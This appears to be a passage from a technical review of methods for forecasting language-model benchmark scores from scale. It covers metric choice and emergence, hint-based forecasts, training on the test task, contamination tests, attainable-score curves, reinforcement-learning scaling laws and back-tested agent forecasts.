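Schaeffer and colleagues examined claims of emergence on BIG-bench, which uses 39 metrics. In a list compiled by hand by another researcher, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This percentage is hard to interpret alone, because metrics used by many tasks will account for many claims anyway. It is more convincing that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the same tasks were scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the choices and the right answer. Schaeffer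 and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in small image networks by scoring them with a deliberately harsh metric.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answer improved with scale among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this at best a partial explanation for the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared on many multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be fully right. They also could not predict from the loss at what scale accuracy would rise.

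Changing the metric does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues scored training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, using accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. A likely reason is that a continuous metric can also have a chance level. A model that can't tell the four choices apart gives each a probability of about 25%, for a Brier score of about 0.75, even if its general language ability improves.

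According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that models trained from different random starting points can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. This happened with Zhao and colleagues' counting task.

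Such a split matters for a forecast even if the average score rises smoothly with scale. Suppose runs that acquire an ability score 80% and the others 5%, and that the share of runs acquiring it rises with scale from 10% to 50% to 90%. The average then rises from 12.5% to 42.5% to 72.5%. A developer who trains one model at the middle scale will get about 5% or about 80%, so a perfect forecast of the average will miss that model's score by about 37.5 points.

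### Converting a smooth metric back into accuracy

A forecast of a smooth metric still has to be converted into accuracy, the second step of two-step prediction, and a small error can grow in the conversion. If the forecast for the ten-token answer is 90% per token and the actual value is 93%, the forecast score is 35% and the actual score is 48%, so an error of 3 points grows to more than 13.

A forecaster can avoid the conversion by measuring the tiny accuracies directly, but that takes many attempts. Measuring a success rate of one in a thousand with a standard error of a fifth of that rate requires about 25,000 attempts, and a rate of one in a million requires about 25 million for the same relative precision.

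On multiple-choice tests there is the further difficulty that a wrong choice can overtake the right one even as the right one gains probability. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the calculation of accuracy step by step in five model families on twelve benchmarks:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
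2. Convert it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed choices, so that these add up to 100%.
4. Mark the question right if the right choice has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute across a family's models on about 90% of questions. After the third step, the share of such questions was only 40%, and the fourth step weakened the correlations further.

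The third step weakens the correlation with compute because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong choices. Among models that gave the right answer the same probability, the probability of the wrong choices varied by several orders of magnitude. Using the Brier score, which also depends on the wrong choices, did not restore the correlation. A metric can therefore be smooth enough to remove a jump in scores and still be hard to forecast.

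Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues say that shifts in probability among the wrong choices do not cancel out in a benchmark average. Bhagia and colleagues still forecast MMLU scores accurately from the loss on right answers alone, so these shifts need not make averages unpredictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong choice on every question instead. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the right choice, but they do not know whether anyone can extrapolate them accurately enough to predict scores.

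### Making the benchmark easier

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the score but give the models help. They vary the amount of help, the hint level $H$, so that $H = 0$ is the original benchmark and small models score above zero at higher levels. They tested three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
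- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of its words. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees 30% of them.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token as the small model writes its answer.

For truncation and masking on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the solutions stop before the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it. In logit mixing, each model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method adds the two:

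$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The method then draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Suppose, for example, that the small model scores a wrong token 2 units above the right one, while the teacher scores the right token 4 units above the wrong one. With standard sampling and only these two tokens, the chance of drawing the right one is 12% at $H = 0$, 50% at $H = 0.5$ and 88% at $H = 1$.

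Without hints, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems. With half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fit all scales and hint levels together. With $x$ for the logarithm (base 10) of scale, their formula is

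$$\text{accuracy}(x, H) = \max\!\left(F,\; B + \frac{A - B}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right).$$

$F$ is the floor where accuracy stays until it begins to rise, and $B$ and $A$ are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the effects of scale and hints, and $\beta_3$ shifts the curve. Entering the target's scale and setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

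In the following invented example, the floor is 0 and the ceiling 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 50% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

Ten times the compute raises the smaller model's score from 12% to 50%, the same effect as adding 0.25 of hint. The model at 10²¹ FLOP scores 50% with a hint of 0.5, so a model without hints should need two further tenfold increases in compute, to 10²³ FLOP, to reach the same score. This calculation does not use the two unhinted scores, 0.2% and 1.8%. It assumes that a tenfold increase in compute continues to have the same effect as 0.25 of hint all the way down to $H = 0$.

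The measurements roughly support that assumption. The joint formula, fitted to all the models, had an average error of 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Separate curves for each model and each hint level had errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points but used many more parameters.

A hint is useful only if it separates models that all score zero without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a hint that has probability $H$ of replacing the model's answer with the correct one. At $H = 0.5$, every model that would otherwise score 0% scores 50%, whatever its underlying ability. They prove that hinted scores cannot improve a forecast if they depend only on the unhinted score.

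Repeated attempts can also serve as a hint. Schaeffer and colleagues used them to get a signal from weak models in their 2025 study of Pythia. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated each doubling of the number of attempts as one unit of $H$, and their forecasts were generally better than with the standard curve but worse than with partial solutions.

### Forecast errors by family

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared hinted forecasts with a standard two-parameter logistic curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores. They forecast the scores of Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the errors, in points, that they reported for the largest model in each family. "Partial solutions" is the average of the forecasts from truncation and masking.

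| Family and benchmark | Models in the fit | Hints | Error with hints | Error of standard curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, GSM8K | Up to 10²⁰ FLOP | Logit mixing | Less than 3 | 13 too low |
| Delphi, GSM8K | Average over nine sets of small models | Logit mixing | 3.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5, AIME | Two smallest | Partial solutions | 3.0 | 88.2 too high |
| Qwen2.5, AIME | All but the largest | Logit mixing | 6.4 | – |
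| Gemma-3, AIME | Various | Partial solutions | Chart only | Chart only |
| Qwen3, Humanity's Last Exam | Various | Partial solutions | Chart only | Chart only |
| Qwen3.5, Humanity's Last Exam | Various | Partial solutions | Chart only | Chart only |

The median error across all families was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points with the standard curve. Forecasts from partial solutions were more accurate than the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons.

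The Delphi result is the strongest. The largest model scored 25.9%, and the hinted forecast came within 3 points of that at an extrapolation ratio of 1,000. The standard curve was still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10²² FLOP. The hinted forecast's largest error across the nine sets of small models was 6.6 points, so its accuracy did not depend on a lucky choice of set.

The standard curve's predictions are too low in these results but too high in the chart that opens the paper, because the two fits use different sets of models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the curve in the chart to the three smallest Delphi models, which used at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They fitted the curve that falls 13 points short to models that used up to 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding a few more near-zero scores was enough to turn an overestimate into an underestimate, as one would expect if such scores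 barely constrain the curve.

This instability also makes the standard curve a weak baseline. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, repeating the better score of the two smallest models would have been off by about 12 points instead of 88. The published scores allow the same check for Gemma-3 on AIME and Qwen3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Over these three families, with at least two models in each fit, repeating the best small model's score would have had a median error of about 7 points. Hints therefore probably improve on a sensible baseline by much less than the difference between the medians of 21 and 4.3. Delphi is an exception, because repeating the best score from models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP would have been off by about 24 points.

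The Delphi forecast also needed repeated training runs, so Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. With only the original model at each compute budget, logit mixing had an average error of 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Partial solutions were less reliable on their own. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation, masking gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high, so the average of the two benefits from errors that happen to cancel.

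### Excluded cases and requirements

The main comparison leaves out pairs of families and benchmarks where the models all scored zero or all scored above zero. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on Humanity's Last Exam and Qwen3 on AIME appear only in an appendix, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME. Leaving out families whose models all score zero is a problem for safety teams, who also need to know how often a method predicts an ability that does not appear. Forecasters can't apply this rule in advance because it depends on the score they are trying to predict.

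All the forecasts are back-tests, and only the Delphi forecasts use training compute. For the four released families, $x$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters, so these results test whether a family's scores follow model size. If the larger models also trained on more text or received different post-training, the fitted effect of size includes the effects of those differences.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two-step prediction, but only on Delphi and outside the main comparison. They predicted bits per byte on the solutions from compute, then accuracy from bits per byte. When they used only the small models, the forecast stayed near zero and was 16 to 24 points too low, because the second step again fits a curve to near-zero scores. They then added eleven stronger models from outside the suite, as Marin does. The second curve fitted well, but when the forecast had to extrapolate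 far, errors in the predicted bits per byte still made the accuracy forecasts poor. The largest Delphi model lies close to the steepest part of that curve, where a small error in bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy most. For the released families, bits per byte changed too irregularly with size for the method to work.

Hinted scores also helped rank seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME. With truncation hints, one attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five attempts without hints. With masking hints, the ranking was no better than one from a single attempt without hints, because some families benefited more from the hints than others. Hints can therefore mislead forecasters who compare families. On Humanity's Last Exam, where seven models scored between 1.7% and 3.0%, ranking them by loss on correct solutions was slightly worse than chance, another case in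 which a smooth metric was a poor substitute for accuracy.

In these experiments, logit mixing needed a teacher with the same tokenizer as the small model. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the solution in its prompt. For the released families, they had to use a teacher from the same family. With Qwen2.5, smaller models then scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels, because their logits were flatter and the teacher's logits dominated the mix. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but they chose that correction after seeing the problem.

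Truncation and masking need correct solutions, and a model must be able to use them. Below 10²² FLOP, Delphi models scored at most 12% with truncation even when they saw the whole solution without its answer. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues obtained the solutions from frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They had to drop any question for which they could not generate a correct solution, which is one reason they used only 176 of the 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The tests therefore cover only problems that some existing model can solve. To forecast an ability that no model has yet, a safety team would need human experts to write the solutions.

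## How post-training and newer training recipes move the trend

A trend fitted to one generation of models can give a wrong forecast for the next, even at the same pretraining compute, because developers keep changing their training methods. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast the trend moves and whether pretraining results still predict the finished model's score.

### Why equal compute gives unequal scores

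Data selection is one cause of shifts in the trend between scale and benchmark scores. Google and Meta chose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. Another cause is instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on example requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded responses, such as correct answers, more likely. Some developers also put instructions or question-and-answer text into pretraining itself, so even a base model may have been trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses.

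Some of these changes add very little training compute. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trained models for three passes through about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions. This adds about 0.005% to the training compute of a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Llama 2. Yet many older models that had scored at chance level gained 10 points or more.

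### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test's tasks during training. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes comparisons between families misleading if some developers do more of it than others.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that date, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024, so the "newer" models are now old. They fitted

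$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta I,$$

where $r$ is chance level, $c$ is the point on the log-compute axis at which scores start to rise, and $I$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number $\theta$ is then the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the generations almost disappeared.

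| Test and format | Gap between generations, in points | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, choosing a letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, scoring the text of each answer | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, scoring the text of each answer | 1.2 | – |
| MMLU, scoring the text of each answer | 0.8 | – |

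No gap below 2 points was statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the gap artificially by training a copy of each larger older model, but not the original, on the task data. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and further training of both groups removed this lead.

There is strong evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came mainly from being better at the format. The lead vanished when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of asking for a letter, although the questions tested the same knowledge. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems also teaches mathematics. The newer models may have been better at mathematics until the older ones caught up through this training.

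Without the adjustment, every Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU, and Qwen1.5 scores higher than Llama 2 at equal compute. After equal training on the task, all three families follow similar trends. Some of the family offsets described earlier may reflect how much each family had already been trained on the task.

Giving every model the same training also makes small models' scores more useful for prediction. Among the older models, MMLU scores started to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, they started to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of 23 lower, and a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variance instead of 63%. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the late rise. A developer whose small models score near chance could use this method to make a forecast, but it would apply only to a target model that receives the same training, not to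 a base model without it.

### Leaked test questions

A model trained on AIME problems from earlier years has practised the task and may do better on new problems too. If its training text contained the problems and answers it is tested on, which is called contamination, it can score well from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems.

Contamination cannot easily explain the gaps in the table. A model that had memorised HellaSwag questions should benefit in both formats, but the newer models were ahead in only one.

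A developer can search its training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. Outsiders seldom have the training text, so they have to look for signs of leaks in the scores.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses one such test on AIME 2025, whose problems became public in February 2025. Only models released after that date could have trained on them. All the models came out after MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, so a leak there could have affected any of them. The researchers fitted

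$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{AIME}) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma\, I_{\text{after}},$$

where $I_{\text{after}}$ is 1 for models released after AIME 2025. A positive $\gamma$ means that these models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores suggest. Across 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible. Even a significant result would not have proved a leak, because later models may also have had better training in competition mathematics.

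### A curve for the best models at each compute level

Equal training removes differences between recipes, but a developer planning a run wants to know what current recipes can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates how high scores reach at each level of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and roughly 2,000 that the researchers evaluated themselves. Most of the models were post-trained. The paper assigns each model the pretraining compute of its base model, so dozens of models built on Llama 3 8B have the same compute value.

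The curve is again an S-curve in log compute, constrained not to fall as compute rises. It estimates the 98th percentile of scores rather than their middle, because a model 1 point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the fitting error as a model 1 point below it. This weighting pushes the curve up until about 2% of models lie above it.

Using the single best score would be less reliable, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models tested and is vulnerable to outliers. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model from that base scored 36%. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

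One test of whether the curve lasts divides the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters through March 2025. It fits the curve to one period and checks what share of the next period's models lie below it. If 96% lie below it instead of the intended 98%, the coverage error is −2 points.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Result on the next period |
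|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Some upward drift at first |
| BBH | 70.0% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| MATH Level 5 (its hardest problems) | 53.9% | Clear upward drift |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Coverage error within 2 points |

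### What the period tests can show

These coverage errors measure the share of models below the curve, so "within 2 points" does not mean that the curve predicted scores to within 2 points. An error of −2 means that twice as many models as intended scored above the curve. The error can never exceed +2, because at most 100% of models can lie below the curve. A curve just above the best model's score and a curve 30 points too high therefore both get +2. In a compute range with only 50 later models, one more model above the curve changes the coverage by 2 points.

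The comparison with simpler methods is therefore more informative than the errors alone. The fitting error gives more weight to models above the curve but also counts how far the others fall below it.

| Method | Average coverage error on later models | Fitting error on later models (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all compute levels | 3.6% | 6.23 |
| A separate constant for each compute range | 2.8% | 5.00 |
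| Flexible rising curve | 2.4% | 4.92 |
| S-curve | 2.2% | 4.93 |

The S-curve's fitting error is only 21% lower than that of a constant that ignores compute. Separate constants for each compute range have almost as low an error, so the data provide little support for the exact shape of the curve.

The researchers also left out later models whose compute fell outside the range of the fit. The tests therefore show whether the curve drifted from one period to the next, not whether it extrapolates to larger models, so an extrapolation ratio like those in the ladder studies does not apply.

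The trend's stability also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the older version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, attainable scores rose sharply between the first two periods and then levelled off. By the third period, only MMLU still showed a clear rise with compute. The paper suggests that the tests had become too old or that their questions had leaked.

Attainable scores on the newer leaderboard rose most in mathematics. A separate fit, based on model size and release date, estimates that a 13-billion-parameter model could attain 3% on MATH Level 5 at the earliest date in the data and 94% at the latest. The corresponding estimates for MMLU-Pro are 15% and 52%. Some of this rise may reflect greater compute, because newer models of a given size often train on more text. Among frontier models with known compute, MATH Level 5 scores showed no gain from compute,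 but scores rose with compute on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of GPQA questions.

### Qwen3, Gemma-3 and other new families

The newly evaluated models extend the test to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. They include families that were not used to fit the original curves, such as Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On five of the six benchmarks, the new models' best scores were at or below the old curves. On MATH Level 5, several models scored well above the curve, mostly those with high pretraining compute.

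This is useful evidence that newer recipes did not quickly make the old limits obsolete, but a curve can also stay above every new model because it is too high. The paper reports one combined result for the new families and does not predict the score of any individual Qwen3 or Gemma-3 model. The sample also leans towards small models. The largest Qwen3 group has 90 models built on the 4-billion-parameter base, and the largest Gemma-3 group has 42 built on the 1-billion-parameter base.

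A model family can also score far below the limit. If the curve puts the limit at 56% on MMLU-Pro for 10²⁴ FLOP, a model trained with an average recipe might score much lower. To predict its score, a forecaster would still need the family's offset or the scores of its smaller models.

### When more compute gives a lower base score

*Prescriptive Scaling* finds that base models with more pretraining compute often score lower than those with less. The best scores among post-trained models rise much more consistently with compute. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's score.

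Part of this contrast is statistical. The base-model comparison uses single models from different developers, while the post-trained curve follows the 98th percentile of a large group of models across many compute levels. One badly trained model can break the order among base models but hardly affects that percentile. A fairer test would compare each base model with the best version anyone had made from it.

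Base models come close to the post-trained limit on MMLU-Pro but fall far short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training adds the most. A forecast from pretraining alone is therefore more likely to hold for a knowledge test like MMLU-Pro than for mathematics or instruction following.

### Adding reinforcement learning to the law

A scaling law can include the amount of reinforcement learning a model will receive, if the developer knows it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out such a law using chess, where they could control all the training data and check every answer exactly. They pretrained models on human games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The law comes from 36 runs with four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters.

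Let $L$ be the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute used for reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved is

$$R = f(L) + g(N, D)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20).$$

The first term is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The second adds or subtracts $g$ for each tenfold change from that amount. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at 10²⁰ FLOP, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99. Models trained on ten times as many tokens also improved faster, with $g$ about 1.7 points higher.

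A complete forecast first predicts the loss from $N$ and $D$ with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which was typically off by about 0.01. With the published coefficients, an error of that size can move the final score by 3 points, from 24% at a loss of 0.50 to 27% at a loss of 0.49.

The hardest test left out every run of one model size, refitted all the formulas and predicted the missing runs.

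| Size left out | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.3 |
| 50 million | 1.6 |
| 200 million | 1.7 |
| 680 million | 4.8 |

Only the last row involves predicting a larger model from smaller ones, and its error is about three times as large as the others. This difference isn't visible in the average over all runs, which is 2.4 points. The target had 3.4 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, but the smaller models covered similar amounts of pretraining compute, so the test extrapolates mainly in size. Shen and colleagues treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect beyond 680 million parameters. They also predicted runs with 410 million parameters, which falls between two model sizes in the fit, and were off by 3 to 4 points.

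The law predicts the overall level of a run's scores better than how they change during training. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and forecast its scores, a flat line at the run's own average would usually have fitted better than the forecast. A forecaster could not know that average beforehand, and some runs' scores barely changed during reinforcement learning, so even small errors could make the forecast fit worse than the flat line. The law also assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of $C_{\text{RL}}$, which fails as they approach a ceiling.

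A check on mathematics problems used language models of only one size, 1 billion parameters, at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Lower loss again predicted higher scores after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained for longer improved faster. Because the check covered one size, it could not test whether results from small models predict those of a larger one.

The chess law also predicts that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with model size, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If language models follow the same pattern, a curve based on pretraining compute alone would omit a growing part of the total.

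### Judging a base model before post-training

A developer who already has several base models can test them instead of relying on a formula. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models that solve more test problems in at least one of several attempts generally also solve more in the same number of attempts after reinforcement learning. This doesn't work for coding agents, which must use tools over many steps to fix a bug in a large program. Base models almost never complete such a task, so nearly all of them score zero.

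In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) replay successful attempts by finished models, running the task's tests after every code change until they find the first change that makes the tests pass. They then start the base model from the point just before that change and measure how much probability it gives to the change, whether it can pick the change from four options, and whether it can produce a working change in 16 tries.

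They did this for ten base models whose post-trained versions had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults.

| Measurement on the base model | Rank correlation with the score after post-training |
|---|---|
| Working change in at least one of 16 attempts | 0.988 |
| Probability of the successful change | 0.964 |
| Choice among four changes | 0.903 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.830 |
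| HumanEval | −0.394 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.988 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI used for its GPT-4 forecast, ranked these base models worse than chance would on average.

Yu and colleagues predict only a ranking, so a developer could use their method to choose between base models but not to estimate how many faults the chosen model will fix. The method also requires a trained base model and does not take compute as an input. The ten models include three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, so part of the agreement may reflect larger models doing better on both measures. Ranking the same ten models by training compute would show how much the new measurements add.

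## Checking forecasts for frontier models with undisclosed compute

The developers of the strongest models usually publish neither the training compute nor the results of smaller models trained the same way. Outsiders therefore have no smaller models' results to extrapolate from and don't know what compute value to extrapolate to. They can instead base a forecast on an estimate of the compute, the model's release date, or a score for its general capability, but only a forecast that uses estimated compute can directly test a compute scaling law.

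### Substitutes for known compute

An estimate of training compute can be wrong by a large factor. With the slope from the earlier example, 0.8 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a threefold overestimate raises a forecast from 50% to 59%.

If the model does not exist yet, the forecaster also has to guess how much compute the developer will use. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over the same period, the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster who assumed that the best models would follow that growth would have expected them to use 56 times GPT-4's compute, at least 19 times what most of them used.

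A general capability score sums up a model's results on many tasks in one number. One example is the first principal component of its benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues used. Another is its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. A future model has no such score yet, so the forecaster has to predict the score first.

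Release dates are almost always public, and a forecaster can choose a future one, but a date doesn't measure anything about how the developer trained the model.

### Why a date trend does not confirm a compute law

Suppose that the best models' log-odds on a benchmark depend on their compute $C$ and on methods that improve steadily with time $t$, in years:

$$\operatorname{logit}(Q) = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} C + \gamma t.$$

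If the compute of these models grows by a factor of $10^g$ a year, their scores change linearly over time, with slope $\beta g + \gamma$. The forecaster can measure this slope but not $\beta g$ and $\gamma$ separately. The table shows two hypothetical explanations of the same trend, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year, so $g$ is about 0.7, and that the current best model scores 50%.

| | Mostly compute | Mostly methods |
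|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold compute, $\beta$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain per year from methods, $\gamma$ | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Score in a year if compute keeps growing | 82% | 82% |
| Score in a year if compute stays the same | 61% | 76% |

If a forecast of 82% came true, the result would fit both explanations equally well. It would also fit a world in which compute had no effect and $\gamma$ was 1.5. To estimate the two parts separately, a forecaster needs models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. Identifying such models requires the compute figures that frontier developers withhold.

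### Six methods on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives the most thorough comparison of compute and release date as inputs. It forecasts the frontier, meaning the best score reached by a given date or with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of a typical model. Its six methods pair each input with one of three routes to a benchmark score. The direct route fits an S-curve from the input to the score. The other two first fit a straight line from the input to a capability score, either the Elo rating or the first principal component, and then an S-curve from that to the benchmark score.

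To allow for models trained for longer than is compute-optimal, Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The compute figures cover only pretraining.

The back-test used 38 models with both Elo ratings and public leaderboard scores, ordered by release date and divided into four groups of about equal size. Forecasts for each group after the first used data from all the earlier groups. The benchmarks were IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in points, which weights large misses more heavily than a plain average does.

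| Input | Direct | Through Elo rating | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the two best results, but this is weak evidence that it is the better input. Compute did slightly better on the direct route, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because each test group had only a few frontier models. When they predicted the scores of all the models using an S-curve alone, the error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with release date. This makes sense because developers release weak and strong models in the same month, so models with the same date can have very different scores. Among record-setting models, the date also reflects better methods, which the compute figure doesn't include.

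The straight lines fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.91 for both inputs and both capability scores. A later model joins the frontier only if it at least matches the best earlier score, so frontier scores can't fall, which partly explains the close fit.

### Forecasts for agents in January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line:

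- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real faults in open-source Python projects for the agent to fix.
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.

The forecasts used release date and Elo rating because both are public for almost every frontier model. This method ranked second in the back-test, which included no agent benchmarks.

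An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the faults in SWE-bench when it used a simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, but 62.2% when it used the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts. The "low elicitation" forecast predicts scores with a simple scaffold, no tuning for the benchmark and no extra inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. They fitted this forecast to 17 models they ran themselves in one scaffold. The "high elicitation" forecast predicts the best publicly reported result with any scaffold. They made only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench, using eight models' results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

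The paper's abstract and results section give the two SWE-bench forecasts for January 2026 as 54% and 87%, but a list of contributions in the same version gives 55% and 85%. The difference changes each grade by at most 2 points.

The paper's definitions determine which published scores to compare with the forecasts. The closest match to low elicitation on SWE-bench is the "bash only" comparison, in which SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in the same minimal scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score in that comparison, 76.8%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). The high-elicitation outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which lists the best scores at the end of 2025.

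| Forecast | Predicted | Published score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 22.8 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 points too high |
| Cybench, low elicitation | 55% | No matching score | – |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 on five of seven tasks | 0.40 too low |

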